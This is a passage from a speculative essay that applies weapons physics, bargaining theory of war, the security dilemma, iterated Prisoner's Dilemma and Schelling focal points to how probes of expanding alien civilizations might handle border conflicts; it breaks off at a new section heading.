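Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits on what civilizations could do, answered this argument in an interview with Wiblin by noting that the asteroid has to hit its target. A planet's position is easy to predict, but an asteroid might completely miss a habitat that has moved 100 metres, and a ship that moves freely is even harder to hit. His calculations for Dyson-sphere lasers gave a similar result. The lasers could boil off planets many light years away, but their operators would see a moving ship only where it had been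 years before. Sandberg's reply works against beams and unguided rocks but is less convincing against a projectile with its own sensors, which Branwen had allowed for. Sandberg concedes that a missile guided by inside information could still be dangerous.

An attacker is also easier to identify when two fronts meet. If civilizations are as rare as Hanson and colleagues estimate, a defender has only one rival within hundreds of millions of light years, and a beam's direction shows which galaxy it came from. Branwen's scenario fits a crowded region better. It also fits a rival divided into factions, because one faction can attack and leave its neighbours to suffer the reprisal. A faction within the home civilization can do the same.

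Korhonen, in *MAD with Aliens?*, argues that an attacker would rarely be confident enough to strike. His case begins with what it can know. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through our galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the information behind it. By then the victim may have sent out colony ships. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify every important target, hit them all, permanently end the victim's power to retaliate, and face no third party willing to step in. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

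P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party).

If an attacker must be right about four independent conditions to avoid retaliation and is 95% sure of each, it still has an 18.5% chance of being attacked in return. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

Survivors would be a lasting danger to the attacker. Korhonen says that 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% a year. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still short for a civilization that wanted permanent safety. He also expects any witnesses to be mostly relatives of the victim or of the attacker. This is nearly certain if the victim is an expanding civilization, because the galaxies best placed to see an attack on one of its colonies would be others it had settled.

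Korhonen's formula leaves open how much damage retaliation would do. From debates about nuclear strategy, he infers that threatening between 1% and 10% of what an attacker has is enough to deter it, and he notes that a single fast probe could endanger a civilization on one planet. One probe would do little harm to a civilization with a whole galaxy, but lasers could do far more. On Millidge's assumptions, a single sunlike star could supply enough energy to pull apart an Earth-sized planet in about a week. If one star in a thousand kept a working laser after a surprise attack, the remaining lasers could destroy billions of such planets a year.

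Deterrence of this kind works against an attacker with fixed assets to lose. An attacker that had already scattered its habitats could ignore most of the reprisal, though a rival might see it dismantling its Dyson spheres. Second-strike forces also need a rule about when to fire. Branwen imagines fleets waiting in deep space for a regular signal from home, with orders to retaliate if it stops, but a broken transmitter would also trigger the attack. Korhonen points out that retaliation between stars doesn't need to be so hasty, because weapons take decades or centuries to arrive. A probe can spend a thousand years confirming what happened before it retaliates, without weakening the threat much.

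### Numbers, age and unequal technology

In Millidge's analysis, defenders win partly because deflecting a projectile takes much less energy than launching one. But an attacker could launch more projectiles. Millidge suggests that a galaxy's laser network might engage hundreds or thousands per second, and that an attacker could send trillions or quintillions. If one installation can stop a thousand per second and starts when they are a light-hour away, projectiles moving at 0.9 of light speed give it 4,000 seconds, enough to stop four million. A trillion well-aimed projectiles would overwhelm 250,000 such installations. If each had a mass of one kilogram, the attacker's galaxy could supply their energy in about a millionth of a second.

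The defender can build more lasers or start shooting earlier. An installation that opened fire when the projectiles were a light year away could stop about 35 billion of them. But the attacker chooses where to concentrate its fire, and it seems no fixed site could count on surviving a salvo of a trillion. Dispersal therefore matters more to the defence than accurate shooting, because it leaves no target worth that many projectiles.

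Numbers matter even more at close range. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) settles every dispute over a planet with a rule that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised for battles. If R and G are the sizes of two forces, and r and g are the rates at which one member of each destroys the other side, then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Under these equations, rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the fight, so the first force wins if rR² is larger than gG². A force's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the effectiveness of its machines. A force with twice as many machines therefore beats one whose machines are less than four times as effective.

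Under this rule, attackers also do better if they arrive together. Ten attackers who meet eight equally good defenders win with six left. If they come in two waves of five, the defenders beat both waves and have almost four left. The model crudely assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone else and that any contact is a battle, so it is of little use for galaxies exchanging fire over millions of years. It suits a single system better, and there the side that started building first has the advantage. Machines that copy themselves double in number at regular intervals, so a side that landed one doubling time earlier has twice as many until material runs short.

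A large gap in technology could overturn all of this, and Millidge assumes there is none. Even if Hanson is right that old civilizations converge, an attacker can't easily tell how advanced a rival is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern beach and decides the inhabitants pose no threat to his galleon. An advanced civilization might even imitate a primitive one to find out who attacks.

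A young civilization is the most vulnerable to attack. Korhonen calculates that a 1,000-kilogram craft moving at half the speed of light carries energy equal to 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. He estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a fusion-powered probe of an old design, approaching at 12% of light speed, only 12 to 24 hours before it hit the Earth. Millidge and Wiblin both say that a mature civilization within range could destroy us with a laser, without warning. Wiblin thinks that people could have backup settlements on random orbits around the sun within 1,000 years. He thinks an attack before then is very unlikely, because life on Earth has been visible for hundreds of millions of years and nobody has attacked. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because if someone had attacked, we would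 not be here to consider it.

The colonies at an expanding civilization's front are also young, because probes settled them last, but distance protects them for a while. Suppose a probe lands in an empty galaxy 2.5 million light years from one the rival holds. The rival can't see the landing for 2.5 million years. A laser fired in response arrives five million years after the landing, and ships at 0.9 of light speed take about 300,000 years longer. Probes travelling at half of light speed and stopping for 50 years every 10 light years could settle a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in about 700,000 years. The colony would then have over four million years to disperse further before the laser arrived. The exception is a rival that had launched its own settlers, or a bombardment of likely landing places, before it knew anyone was there.

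### Attacks that do without bombardment

Bombardment destroys some of what the attacker might want. A successful software attack could capture factories intact and would take few resources, so in the terms used above, s would be close to one and k very small. Millidge thinks advanced AI civilizations would be secure against such attacks, because cryptography heavily favours the defender when the two sides are evenly matched.

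Sandberg disagrees about the danger, and worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions. In his interview with Wiblin, he explains this as a tradeoff between information and energy. Someone who knows exactly what you believe can win you over with a letter. Someone who knows less needs a well-aimed laser, and someone who knows even less has to blow up the neighbourhood.

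Cryptography protects messages from being read or forged, but it doesn't guarantee that the program reading a genuine message has no faults. Identical probes along a front would all share any such fault, as Forethought warned in connection with tampering. Defence might still win in software, but the argument for that is much weaker than the argument from distance and energy, and a probe that opens a rival's messages gives up some of the protection that distance provides.

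At the other extreme, a weapon could leave nothing to hold. Physicists have speculated that empty space could drop into a state of lower energy, and that the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Sandberg calls even this a local problem, because the expansion of the universe would carry distant regions out of its reach. But it would destroy both of two civilizations that share a border, so only a side that valued its rival's destruction above its own survival would set it off.

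### Across a void and inside one system

Distance protects defenders that can move and defenders that need time to react. The table repeats the calculations for four distances. Drift is how far a target could be from its expected position if it had changed speed by one kilometre per second. The warning time applies only if the defender sees the launch.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of the aiming data when a beam arrives | Drift of the target | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c | Emitter needed for a 300 km spot |
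|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 astronomical units (one system) | 2.8 hours | 10,000 km | 9 minutes | 6 metres |
| 10 light years (neighbouring stars) | 20 years | 4 astronomical units | 13 months | 400 km |
| 1,000 light years (one galaxy) | 2,000 years | 420 astronomical units | 110 years | 40,000 km |
| 2.5 million light years (neighbouring galaxies) | 5 million years | 17 light years | 280,000 years | 100 million km |

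Faster projectiles shorten the warning at every distance. At 0.99 of light speed, the warning in the last row falls to about 25,000 years, but the projectile needs nearly five times as much energy per kilogram.

Millidge says the defender keeps only a small advantage between neighbouring systems, or inside a galaxy that two sides have divided. Sandberg also expects the balance between attack and defence to vary with scale. He thinks war is unlikely across large distances but dangerous where everything is close, as in Earth orbit.

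People disagree about whether attack or defense has the advantage even in orbit, where the weapons are known. An article in Inkstick argues that networks of thousands of small satellites are shifting the advantage to the defender, which is the dispersal argument on a tiny scale. *Space* (Townsend 2018), written for a US military website, warns that beliefs about the balance tend to confirm themselves. Commanders who think attack has the advantage write doctrine to match, the doctrine determines what they buy, and the purchases strengthen the belief. The designers of a probe face the same problem with less chance to correct it, because they choose its weapons before launch.

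A star system where both sides already have machines is the hardest to defend. An attacker doesn't have to cross interstellar space or brake in full view, and its first shot may arrive within minutes. Branwen's asteroid attack is most plausible here, since either side can reach the same icy bodies and neither can watch them all. Each can probably wreck what the other has built. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports that the astrobiologist Charles Cockell hopes the fragility of space settlements will keep the peace between them, because a hole in a dome could kill thousands. Machines are sturdier than people in domes, so this restraint may be weaker for probes.

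If Olson is right that two sides would rarely share a galaxy, such systems would be uncommon and would occur only where both sides reached the same galaxy at nearly the same time. Millidge expects the short early wars in those same galaxies.

### What this means for holding and for seizing

Across a void, the balance between attack and defense gives a probe good reason to carry out a threat to "hold and defend". In the earlier payoff table, where a system was worth 10 and a fight cost each side 20, a side facing seizure did better to withdraw than to fight. If instead the attacker wins one time in ten and the defender's costs fall to 5, the attacker expects −19 and the defender expects 4, so the defender does better to fight. A rival that understands the physics can work this out without any message from the defender or knowledge of its reputation.

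The policy has to include the preparations that these numbers depend on. A probe that settles an empty galaxy under "hold and defend" should start dispersing its industry before it sees any rival, even though this is less efficient. It should treat stars and anything built around them as expendable. Its second-strike forces should retaliate only on strong evidence of who attacked, and not merely because a signal has stopped. The probe can't promise to keep every site usable, because a rival can make a star unsafe without taking it.

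In a shared system, the payoffs are again close to those in the original table. A probe told to hold every asteroid it has touched may lose more than it gains by fighting for them, and so may a rival with the same instructions. Since the balance of force won't settle who owns what, the policy needs an ownership rule that both sides could arrive at separately.

"Seize" is most likely to succeed in the same place, against a rival that has just arrived and has built little, all of it around one star. A probe with twice as many machines might win quickly. But it could not be sure that the rival was as weak as it looked, and it would have attacked a civilization that holds other galaxies, some of them probably settled long enough to have lasers. Their reprisal would take millions of years, and its easiest targets would be the fixed sites in the probe's own galaxy, including the star it had won.

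## How two powers that want peace can end up at war

If one side took a shared system by force, both sides would lose something, even if the attacker won. When fighting destroys part of what two sides are fighting over, some division of the whole would have left both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from this point and asks why sensible leaders ever fail to find such a division. He sets aside irrational leaders and those who make others bear the losses, which leaves the wars that neither side wants.

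Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each. In a war, A would win all of it with probability p, and the fighting itself would lose A an amount cA and B an amount cB. A expects p − cA from war and B expects 1 − p − cB. A therefore prefers peace if its share is above p − cA, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + cB. The shares between these limits, which both sides prefer to war, are called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss. If A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

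Both sides can prefer any division of the prize to war. In the payoff table for the default policies, a system was worth 10 and a fight reduced each side's payoff by 20, so even a side that got nothing did better than one that fought.

Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions. First, both sides know that there is one true probability of winning, though they may not know what it is. Second, neither side prefers a gamble for the whole prize to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. A civilization that values two galaxies exactly twice as much as one meets this condition. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough that some split falls within the range both sides prefer to war.

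### What each side hides

A bargain can fail because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose A can take a share of a prize worth 1, and B must then accept the loss or fight. Both agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would reduce A's result by 0.1 and B's by an amount that A knows only to be between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. If A takes 0.6, B never fights. If A takes 0.75, B fights with probability 0.375, but A's average result rises to about 0.656, the highest it can get. A would rather avoid war and agrees with B about their relative strength, but it accepts more than one chance in three of war because taking the larger share gives it a better result on average.

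A learns nothing if B merely announces what it is willing to fight for, because a B that dreaded war would say the same thing to make A take as little as possible. A signal is informative only if a less determined B would be unwilling to send it. Mobilising an army is one such signal, but it can bring on the war it is meant to prevent. Fearon illustrates the difficulty with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders felt almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but the Russians would not have believed mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

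Distance makes it harder for two powers to agree on who would win a war, because each sees only the other's past. The defences that work best across interstellar space add to the problem, because a civilization that hides its retaliatory weapons and keeps spare factories switched off in obscure orbits looks weaker than it is. Suppose a rival counts what it can see and thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while the defender, who knows about the hidden forces, puts the rival's chance at 40%. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed resources by fighting, the rival will not accept less than 80% of them and the defender will not concede more than 50%, so they cannot agree on a split. The home civilization has to decide before launch how much of its strength a probe should let a rival see, because hiding everything protects the forces but invites the attack they are meant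 to deter.

Distance also weakens one motive for war. Fearon notes that a state may fight over something small so that others won't think it is easy to push around. A probe would gain little from doing this, because news of the fight would seldom reach other contacts in time.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that hidden information is a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting teaches each side what the other can do. Fearon himself has observed that after a few years of civil war both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. Between galaxies this information takes millions of years to arrive, so a war that began from a wrong estimate could last far longer before anyone corrected it. Powell also points out that learning about an opponent sometimes leads to war. Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain about Hitler and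 concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fail to agree, because one of them will later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody can stop it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 1 and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A's machines are multiplying faster than B's, and A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. If B fights now, it expects 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it waits, A will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting and will not settle for less, so B can hope for at most 0.2 and does better to fight now.

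A would promise B 0.35 for all time, because the remaining 0.65 is more than the 0.5 that A expects from a war today. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. Powell shows that war follows when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting, and here the shift is 0.3 and the saving is 0.2. A could try to compensate B in advance by leaving it the whole prize until the shift happens. In this example, that would satisfy B only if the period before the shift accounted for at least an eighth of the prize's total value over time.

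Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger. B can have this fear without expecting A to attack later.

The speed at which power shifts also matters. If A's chance of winning a war rose by 0.03 a century and the two sides could revise their division every century, each shift would be smaller than the 0.2 they save by keeping the peace. Distance turns gradual growth into jumps, because neither side can adjust to what it has not yet seen. At ten light years, a question and its answer take 20 years, and machines that double in number every five years multiply sixteenfold in that time. The danger is greatest while both sides are filling a newly reached system or galaxy. Once they have used all the material they can reach and discovered all the technology they can, their relative power should change slowly.

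Fearon notes that a rising power can have reason to limit its own growth, because this may prevent an attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as compensation. Similarly, a probe might leave part of a contested system unmined, where the rival's instruments could confirm that it was untouched.

A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A will hold back only if it has at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A has at most 0.55. No split satisfies both, although many would leave both better off than war. Fearon doubts that this alone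 has caused many wars, and thinks it mostly makes other causes more dangerous by narrowing the range of splits both sides would accept. A first-strike advantage would matter most between two sets of machines in one system.

A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell finds that such shifts make war certain only if a single concession sharply changes the odds of winning. If war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, the change has to be at least d/(1 − d), so if war would destroy a fifth, one concession must shift the odds by a quarter. Giving up one galaxy out of thousands along a border would shift the odds far less than that, but giving up the orbits closest to a system's only star, where most of the energy is, might shift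 them enough.

Two powers can also go to war because deterring each other permanently would use more resources than fighting. Suppose each side holds half of the prize and must spend 0.15 on arms for good to deter the other, which leaves it 0.35. A war that it wins half the time, and that uses up 0.1 of its resources either way, leaves it 0.4 on average, because the winner can disarm. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Civilizations that share a border for billions of years would have to keep spending on arms all that time. If a void separated them, though, war would not end the spending, because an attacker could not get rid of a dispersed rival.

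Finally, a power that wants peace may be unable to guarantee that its promises will be kept. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who are content with what they have cannot bind their successors to stay content. A rival spread over many stars would also have difficulty binding its distant settlements, because a central government would struggle to approve decisions made so far away, as Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias. Machines with fixed instructions might keep promises more reliably than people do, but fixed demands that are incompatible would be another cause of war.

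### Stakes that do not divide

Some stakes may allow no compromise. One of Fearon's examples is which prince should sit on a throne. He thinks such stakes rarely explain a war, because the sides can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell uses the lottery to argue that indivisible stakes create another commitment problem and are not a separate cause of war. If A would win a war with probability p and the war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, A expects p(1 − d) from fighting. A lottery with the same odds gives A an expected p, because nothing is destroyed, and B gains in the same way. So there is always a better outcome than war, but each side must commit to accepting the lottery's result if it loses.

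Most of what two expanding powers would contest is easy to divide. A border can run between any two galaxies, and machines on both sides of a star can use its light. If a single site were indivisible, two probes could let a chance event that neither controls, such as the timing of the star's next flare, decide who gets it. But the losing probe would accept the result only if its instructions told it to, and the winning probe couldn't know in advance whether they did.

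### Precautions that look like threats

The two sides in these examples want more of the same prize, but sides that only want to keep what they hold can also frighten each other into war. In what Jervis calls the security dilemma, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its trade, but that navy inevitably threatened Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built its own, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. A British army memo of 1903 compared the results if Britain, Russia or both built railways toward a disputed frontier in Asia, and favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build.

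*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later study of Jervis's article, describes the dilemma as the rational basis for Jervis's model of a conflict spiral, in which each side reads the other's precautions as aggression and takes further precautions. Jervis argues that how far this goes depends mostly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

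| | Defensive and offensive preparations look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor's preparations give warning | The most dangerous case: a state that wants only safety has to prepare as an aggressor would |
| Defence has the advantage | The safest case | The dilemma remains, but a state can protect itself without matching every move |

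Two civilizations on opposite sides of a void would usually be in the bottom row, and two sets of machines in one system would be closer to the top. Whether they can tell defence from attack depends on what they build, and large lasers are a difficult case. A civilization might build one around a star to push light sails, or to burn incoming projectiles off course. Using light with a wavelength of one micrometre, it would need an emitter about 130 kilometres wide to focus its beam to a spot ten metres in radius on a projectile one light-hour away. The same emitter would make a spot about 890 kilometres in radius at a star ten light years away, smaller than the Earth. A rival there would see a weapon that could destroy its planets, whatever the builders intended.

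Distance reduces the problem but does not remove it. At 2.5 million light years, the beam from that emitter would spread to a radius of about 1.5 times the Earth-sun distance, and an Earth-sized planet would catch less than a billionth of its power. But if all such lasers in a galaxy fired together, with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, they would still break the planet apart in about a month. The rival cannot see whether the lasers' owners have arranged to do this.

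Dispersal could alarm a rival, even though it looks purely defensive. Jervis thinks a state is best placed when it can survive being cheated but would lose heavily if cooperation broke down, because others then have some influence over its behaviour. A civilization that has scattered its habitats and dismantled everything around its stars can survive being cheated, but it has little to lose from a war, so its neighbours may wonder what it is preparing for. It might reassure them by leaving some valuable fixed sites within reach of their lasers, as a kind of hostage.

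Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state builds defences, so peaceful and greedy states look much the same. A peaceful state then has to make a large concession to prove its motives, and the size of the sacrifice may be what makes it informative. In his view, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if defence and attack look different and neither has the advantage. A probe facing a well-defended rival across a void should therefore expect to learn little about what the rival wants, though it also has less need to know.

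Buffer zones are another danger. States often try to control land beyond their borders to protect what they already hold, and then need to protect the new land as well. Jervis quotes the British politician Arthur Balfour, who complained that the gateways to India he had to guard kept moving further from India. A probe ordered to secure every system from which a rival could threaten its territory would advance without limit for purely defensive reasons.

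Experts disagree about how much the balance of attack and defence matters. Fearon points out that if new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, both sides may find war less attractive, since states care most about survival. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) goes further, using a formal model and historical examples to argue that a greater advantage for attackers can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Fearon also denies that mutual fear is enough to explain war, because frightened states could still look for a bargain. This objection may matter less for two probes, since they can't rely on a bargain to prevent war if neither can make a believable offer.

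### The dark forest

The best-known argument for striking first comes from *The Dark Forest*, a novel by Liu Cixin. He compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, each of whom fires on anyone he finds because he cannot be sure of surviving otherwise. The economist Wim Naudé defends a version of this argument in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He assumes that resources are limited, that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and that a weaker civilization may suddenly overtake a stronger one. He concludes that a civilization should keep silent and strike any other it discovers, which would also explain why we see no other civilizations.

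Limited resources make civilizations compete, and Fearon already assumes competition. Two sides can each want all of a limited prize and still both do better by dividing it than by fighting. Scarcity leads to war only if something else prevents the division.

Naudé calls the uncertainty about intentions a suspicion chain. He thinks it would be very hard to break, because the two sides have no common background and every message takes years to arrive. This makes trust difficult, but it is not by itself a reason to attack. A civilization that can defend itself does not need to know what its neighbour wants. An attacker is also as uncertain about the victim's strength as about its intentions, so it can't be sure that a strike will succeed.

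The most serious part of the argument is the possibility of a sudden leap in technology, which is a version of Powell's shifting-power problem. This concern is strongest between a mature civilization and a young one. Two old, expanding civilizations near the limits of technology would have little left to discover, so neither would expect the other to leap ahead. The possibility of a leap also weakens the case for attacking at long range, because the victim may have advanced past the attacker's weapons by the time they arrive.

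The payoffs also depend on the premise that a strike is reliable and takes few resources. In one of Naudé's games, an alien civilization decides whether to strike Earth. If it holds back, Earth can strike instead. Whoever strikes first gains something, the victim gets −1, and peace gives both sides 0. The aliens foresee that Earth would strike, so they strike first. But if a strike uses up more than it gains, neither side strikes. Naudé acknowledges that a strike might also reveal the attacker's location. Suppose an attacker runs the 18.5% risk of punishment worked out earlier from Korhonen's formula, and gains only if it escapes. Striking then leaves it worse off on average if its loss from a reprisal would be more than about 4.4 times the gain, even if the weapons take no resources. Wiblin adds that a long bombardment would be visible across much of the universe and might bring in third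 parties.

The hunters in the story survive by hiding, which a grabby civilization cannot do. If Ivliev is right that expansion by machines can be faint, a rival might not notice it from a distance, but it would when it reached the same system and found someone else's factories there. Brin argues in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that any explanation for the silence of the sky has to cover the exceptions. If 99% of civilizations stayed at home, the remaining 1% would soon dominate the galaxy. The same is true if most civilizations hide, so the rivals that a probe meets will come from the minority that did not.

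A default policy of striking first would also do badly against a copy of itself, because any survivors of the first exchange would feel the fear that the policy had assumed. The argument for striking first is still somewhat persuasive when both powers are in the same system, which is a reason to avoid settling where a rival is already building, if possible. It does not justify attacking galaxies that the probe could not take.

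### Retaliation when both sides make mistakes

If a probe will not strike first, it needs a rule for what to do when someone strikes it. The obvious one is tit-for-tat, which starts peacefully and then does whatever the rival did last. Tit-for-tat won a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which submitted programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each side gains by cheating, or "defecting", but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the usual version, each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

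Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two strict players each misread the other's last move once in a hundred rounds. After the first misreading, one player defects, the other defects in reply, and they take turns punishing each other until another mistake happens, about 50 rounds later on average. That mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or leave both defecting, in which case they need yet another mistake to get out. On average, they take about 150 rounds to return to cooperation. Over a long game, they spend three quarters of their time feuding and average 2.25 points a round, well below the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

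In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a more generous rule that always answers cooperation with cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection. Forgiving too often would let rivals exploit the player. Against a player who forgives with probability g, a rival who defects once gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If the player retaliates in the next round, the rival gets 0 instead of 3, so it loses 3(1 − g) on average. The rival has no net gain from defecting as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most one third. A rival who always defects gets 1 + 4g a round, which is less than the 3 it would get from cooperating if g is under one half. The lower limit applies, so the generous player forgives one defection in three.

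With this change, a single mistake leads to two reprisals on average before the feud ends. At the same error rate of one in a hundred, two generous players cooperate about 98% of the time and average about 2.98 points a round.

Delay weakens this result. If a round lasts as long as light takes to cross the gap, a strict feud of 150 rounds lasts 1,500 years between stars ten light years apart and 375 million years between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Generosity shortens the feud to a few rounds, but each round still takes as long. Delay also weakens deterrence, because the rival gains at once and suffers the reprisal later. If the rival gives a loss at the time of the reprisal only 80% of the weight of a loss today, the largest safe rate of forgiveness falls from one in three to one in six. If the weight is two thirds, the safe rate is zero, and below two thirds even certain retaliation in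 kind does not deter a single defection. A very patient civilization might hardly discount the future at all, but it may still give a distant reprisal less weight if it expects its local colony to be gone by then or its power to have shifted.

Surprisingly, irreversible damage can let a probe forgive a larger share of attacks. Suppose each defection lowers its target's payoff by 10 more points than before, so a lone victim gets −10 and mutual defection gives each side −9. A rival that defects once still gains 2 but now risks losing 13 in a reprisal, so the threat of a reprisal in 2 cases out of 13 is enough to deter it. A probe could forgive about 85% of attacks without inviting more. It would have good reason to, since a mistaken reprisal would also do irreversible damage.

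Fearon notes that tit-for-tat fails between gunslingers, however long they expect to keep meeting, because the one who is cheated may not survive to retaliate. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive a surprise attack can wait out an ambiguous threat, while vulnerable ones must react to the first sign of danger. A generous rule therefore suits dispersed settlements far from a rival, since they can take centuries to find out whether an attack was deliberate. It is a poor fit for a single factory orbiting the same star as a rival's.

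Retaliation can also spread a conflict. Along a border with thousands of contacts, a few fights will probably start by mistake. If the default policy has every probe retaliate for every attack it hears about, those mistakes could eventually spread war along the whole border. Probes that answer only attacks on their own sites would keep the fighting local, but a deliberate aggressor could then take the sites one at a time. As a compromise, distant probes could join in only when several sites that could not have heard from one another report unprovoked attacks. Separate mistakes would rarely produce that pattern, unless the rival's probes all shared the same fault.

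## Border rules that need no talks

Two probes are less likely to fight over a system if both already expect the same one of them to keep it. They can't arrange this before they meet, and neither home civilization knew of the other when it wrote its probe's instructions. So a border rule can help only if each side can guess it alone and expect the other to guess it too.

### Focal points

People often manage to coordinate without communicating, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed with a series of puzzles. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked 41 people to divide $100 into two piles so that the division matched a partner's, 36 split it evenly. Schelling admits his sample was unscientific.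 A focal point is an option that stands out so that each person expects the other to choose it.

Focal points can also settle a conflict. Schelling imagines two parachutists who must find each other but dislike walking. If their maps show one obvious meeting place, they both go there, and whoever landed closer walks less. The other has no way to make a counteroffer. In another version, A knew where B was, B did not know where A was, and each knew how much the other knew. Almost everyone who played A agreed to walk the whole way. A probe that arrives at a star and finds a rival's factories is in a similar position to A, because it knows about the occupant before the occupant knows about it.

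Strangers from different worlds may not find the same things obvious. Schelling notes that ordinary people lost in a circular area might head for the centre, but only people who know some mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Jason Wright's *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (2020) reports that people who played the New York game on an American television programme found each other within hours. They all knew the city's landmarks, but we can be sure of having very little in common with an alien species. Wright considers units built from constants of nature, which Max Planck thought would be meaningful to non-human cultures. Even these units differ depending on which constants a physicist starts from. A border rule that depends on a particular number, such as the width of an empty zone, is therefore hard to guess.

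Two expanding civilizations are in the same situation, since both settle stars and can see whether someone has already built something around one. Schelling also found that a focal point has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house as a meeting place all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. The question of who is already at a star usually has one answer.

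### Fighting for what you hold

In the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists use to study how animals compete for food or territory, a hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks, and two doves share the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 40 and an injury costs the loser 100. Two hawks each win half the time, so each averages (40 − 100)/2 = −30. The home civilization's payoffs are these:

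| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Home plays hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Home plays dove | 0 | 20 |

If a fraction p of rivals play hawk, a hawk averages 40 − 70p and a dove averages 20 − 20p. Hawks average more than doves when p is below 0.4 and less when it is above, so the population settles at 40% hawks, where everyone averages 12.

The biologist John Maynard Smith described a third strategy, called "bourgeois", in which a player plays hawk if it already holds the prize and dove if the other side does. If both sides follow it and each is the holder half the time, nobody fights and each averages 20. Neither can gain by switching strategy while the other does not. Against a bourgeois player, always playing hawk averages 5 and always playing dove averages 10.

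The improvement requires only that both sides notice the same difference between them, without any goodwill or communication. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains property this way. In his game, two players each claim or defer over an asset worth V, and each loses c if both claim. This game, like the choice between seizing and withdrawing, has two equilibria in which one player claims and the other defers, and Myerson interprets the player who claims as the asset's owner. In the third equilibrium, each player independently claims with probability V/(V + c). If V is 99 and c is 1, each player claims 99% of the time, so they clash about 98% of the time, and on average neither gains anything.

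Under these payoffs, a convention in which the newcomer takes the system and the holder leaves would be just as stable. But systems would then change hands whenever someone new arrived, so nobody would have much reason to build in them. A holder that has had time to spread out is also harder to remove, which makes it more willing to fight. Each side can work this out without talking to the other, so a rule favouring the first settler is easier to guess than its reverse.

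Shared expectations can also produce a bad outcome. In another of Myerson's games, two players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. A player who is friendly to an aggressor gets nothing, so if both expect aggression, both do best to be aggressive. A rival whose past encounters were all violent might not follow the convention, so the probe still has to be able to defend itself.

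### Agreeing on who came first

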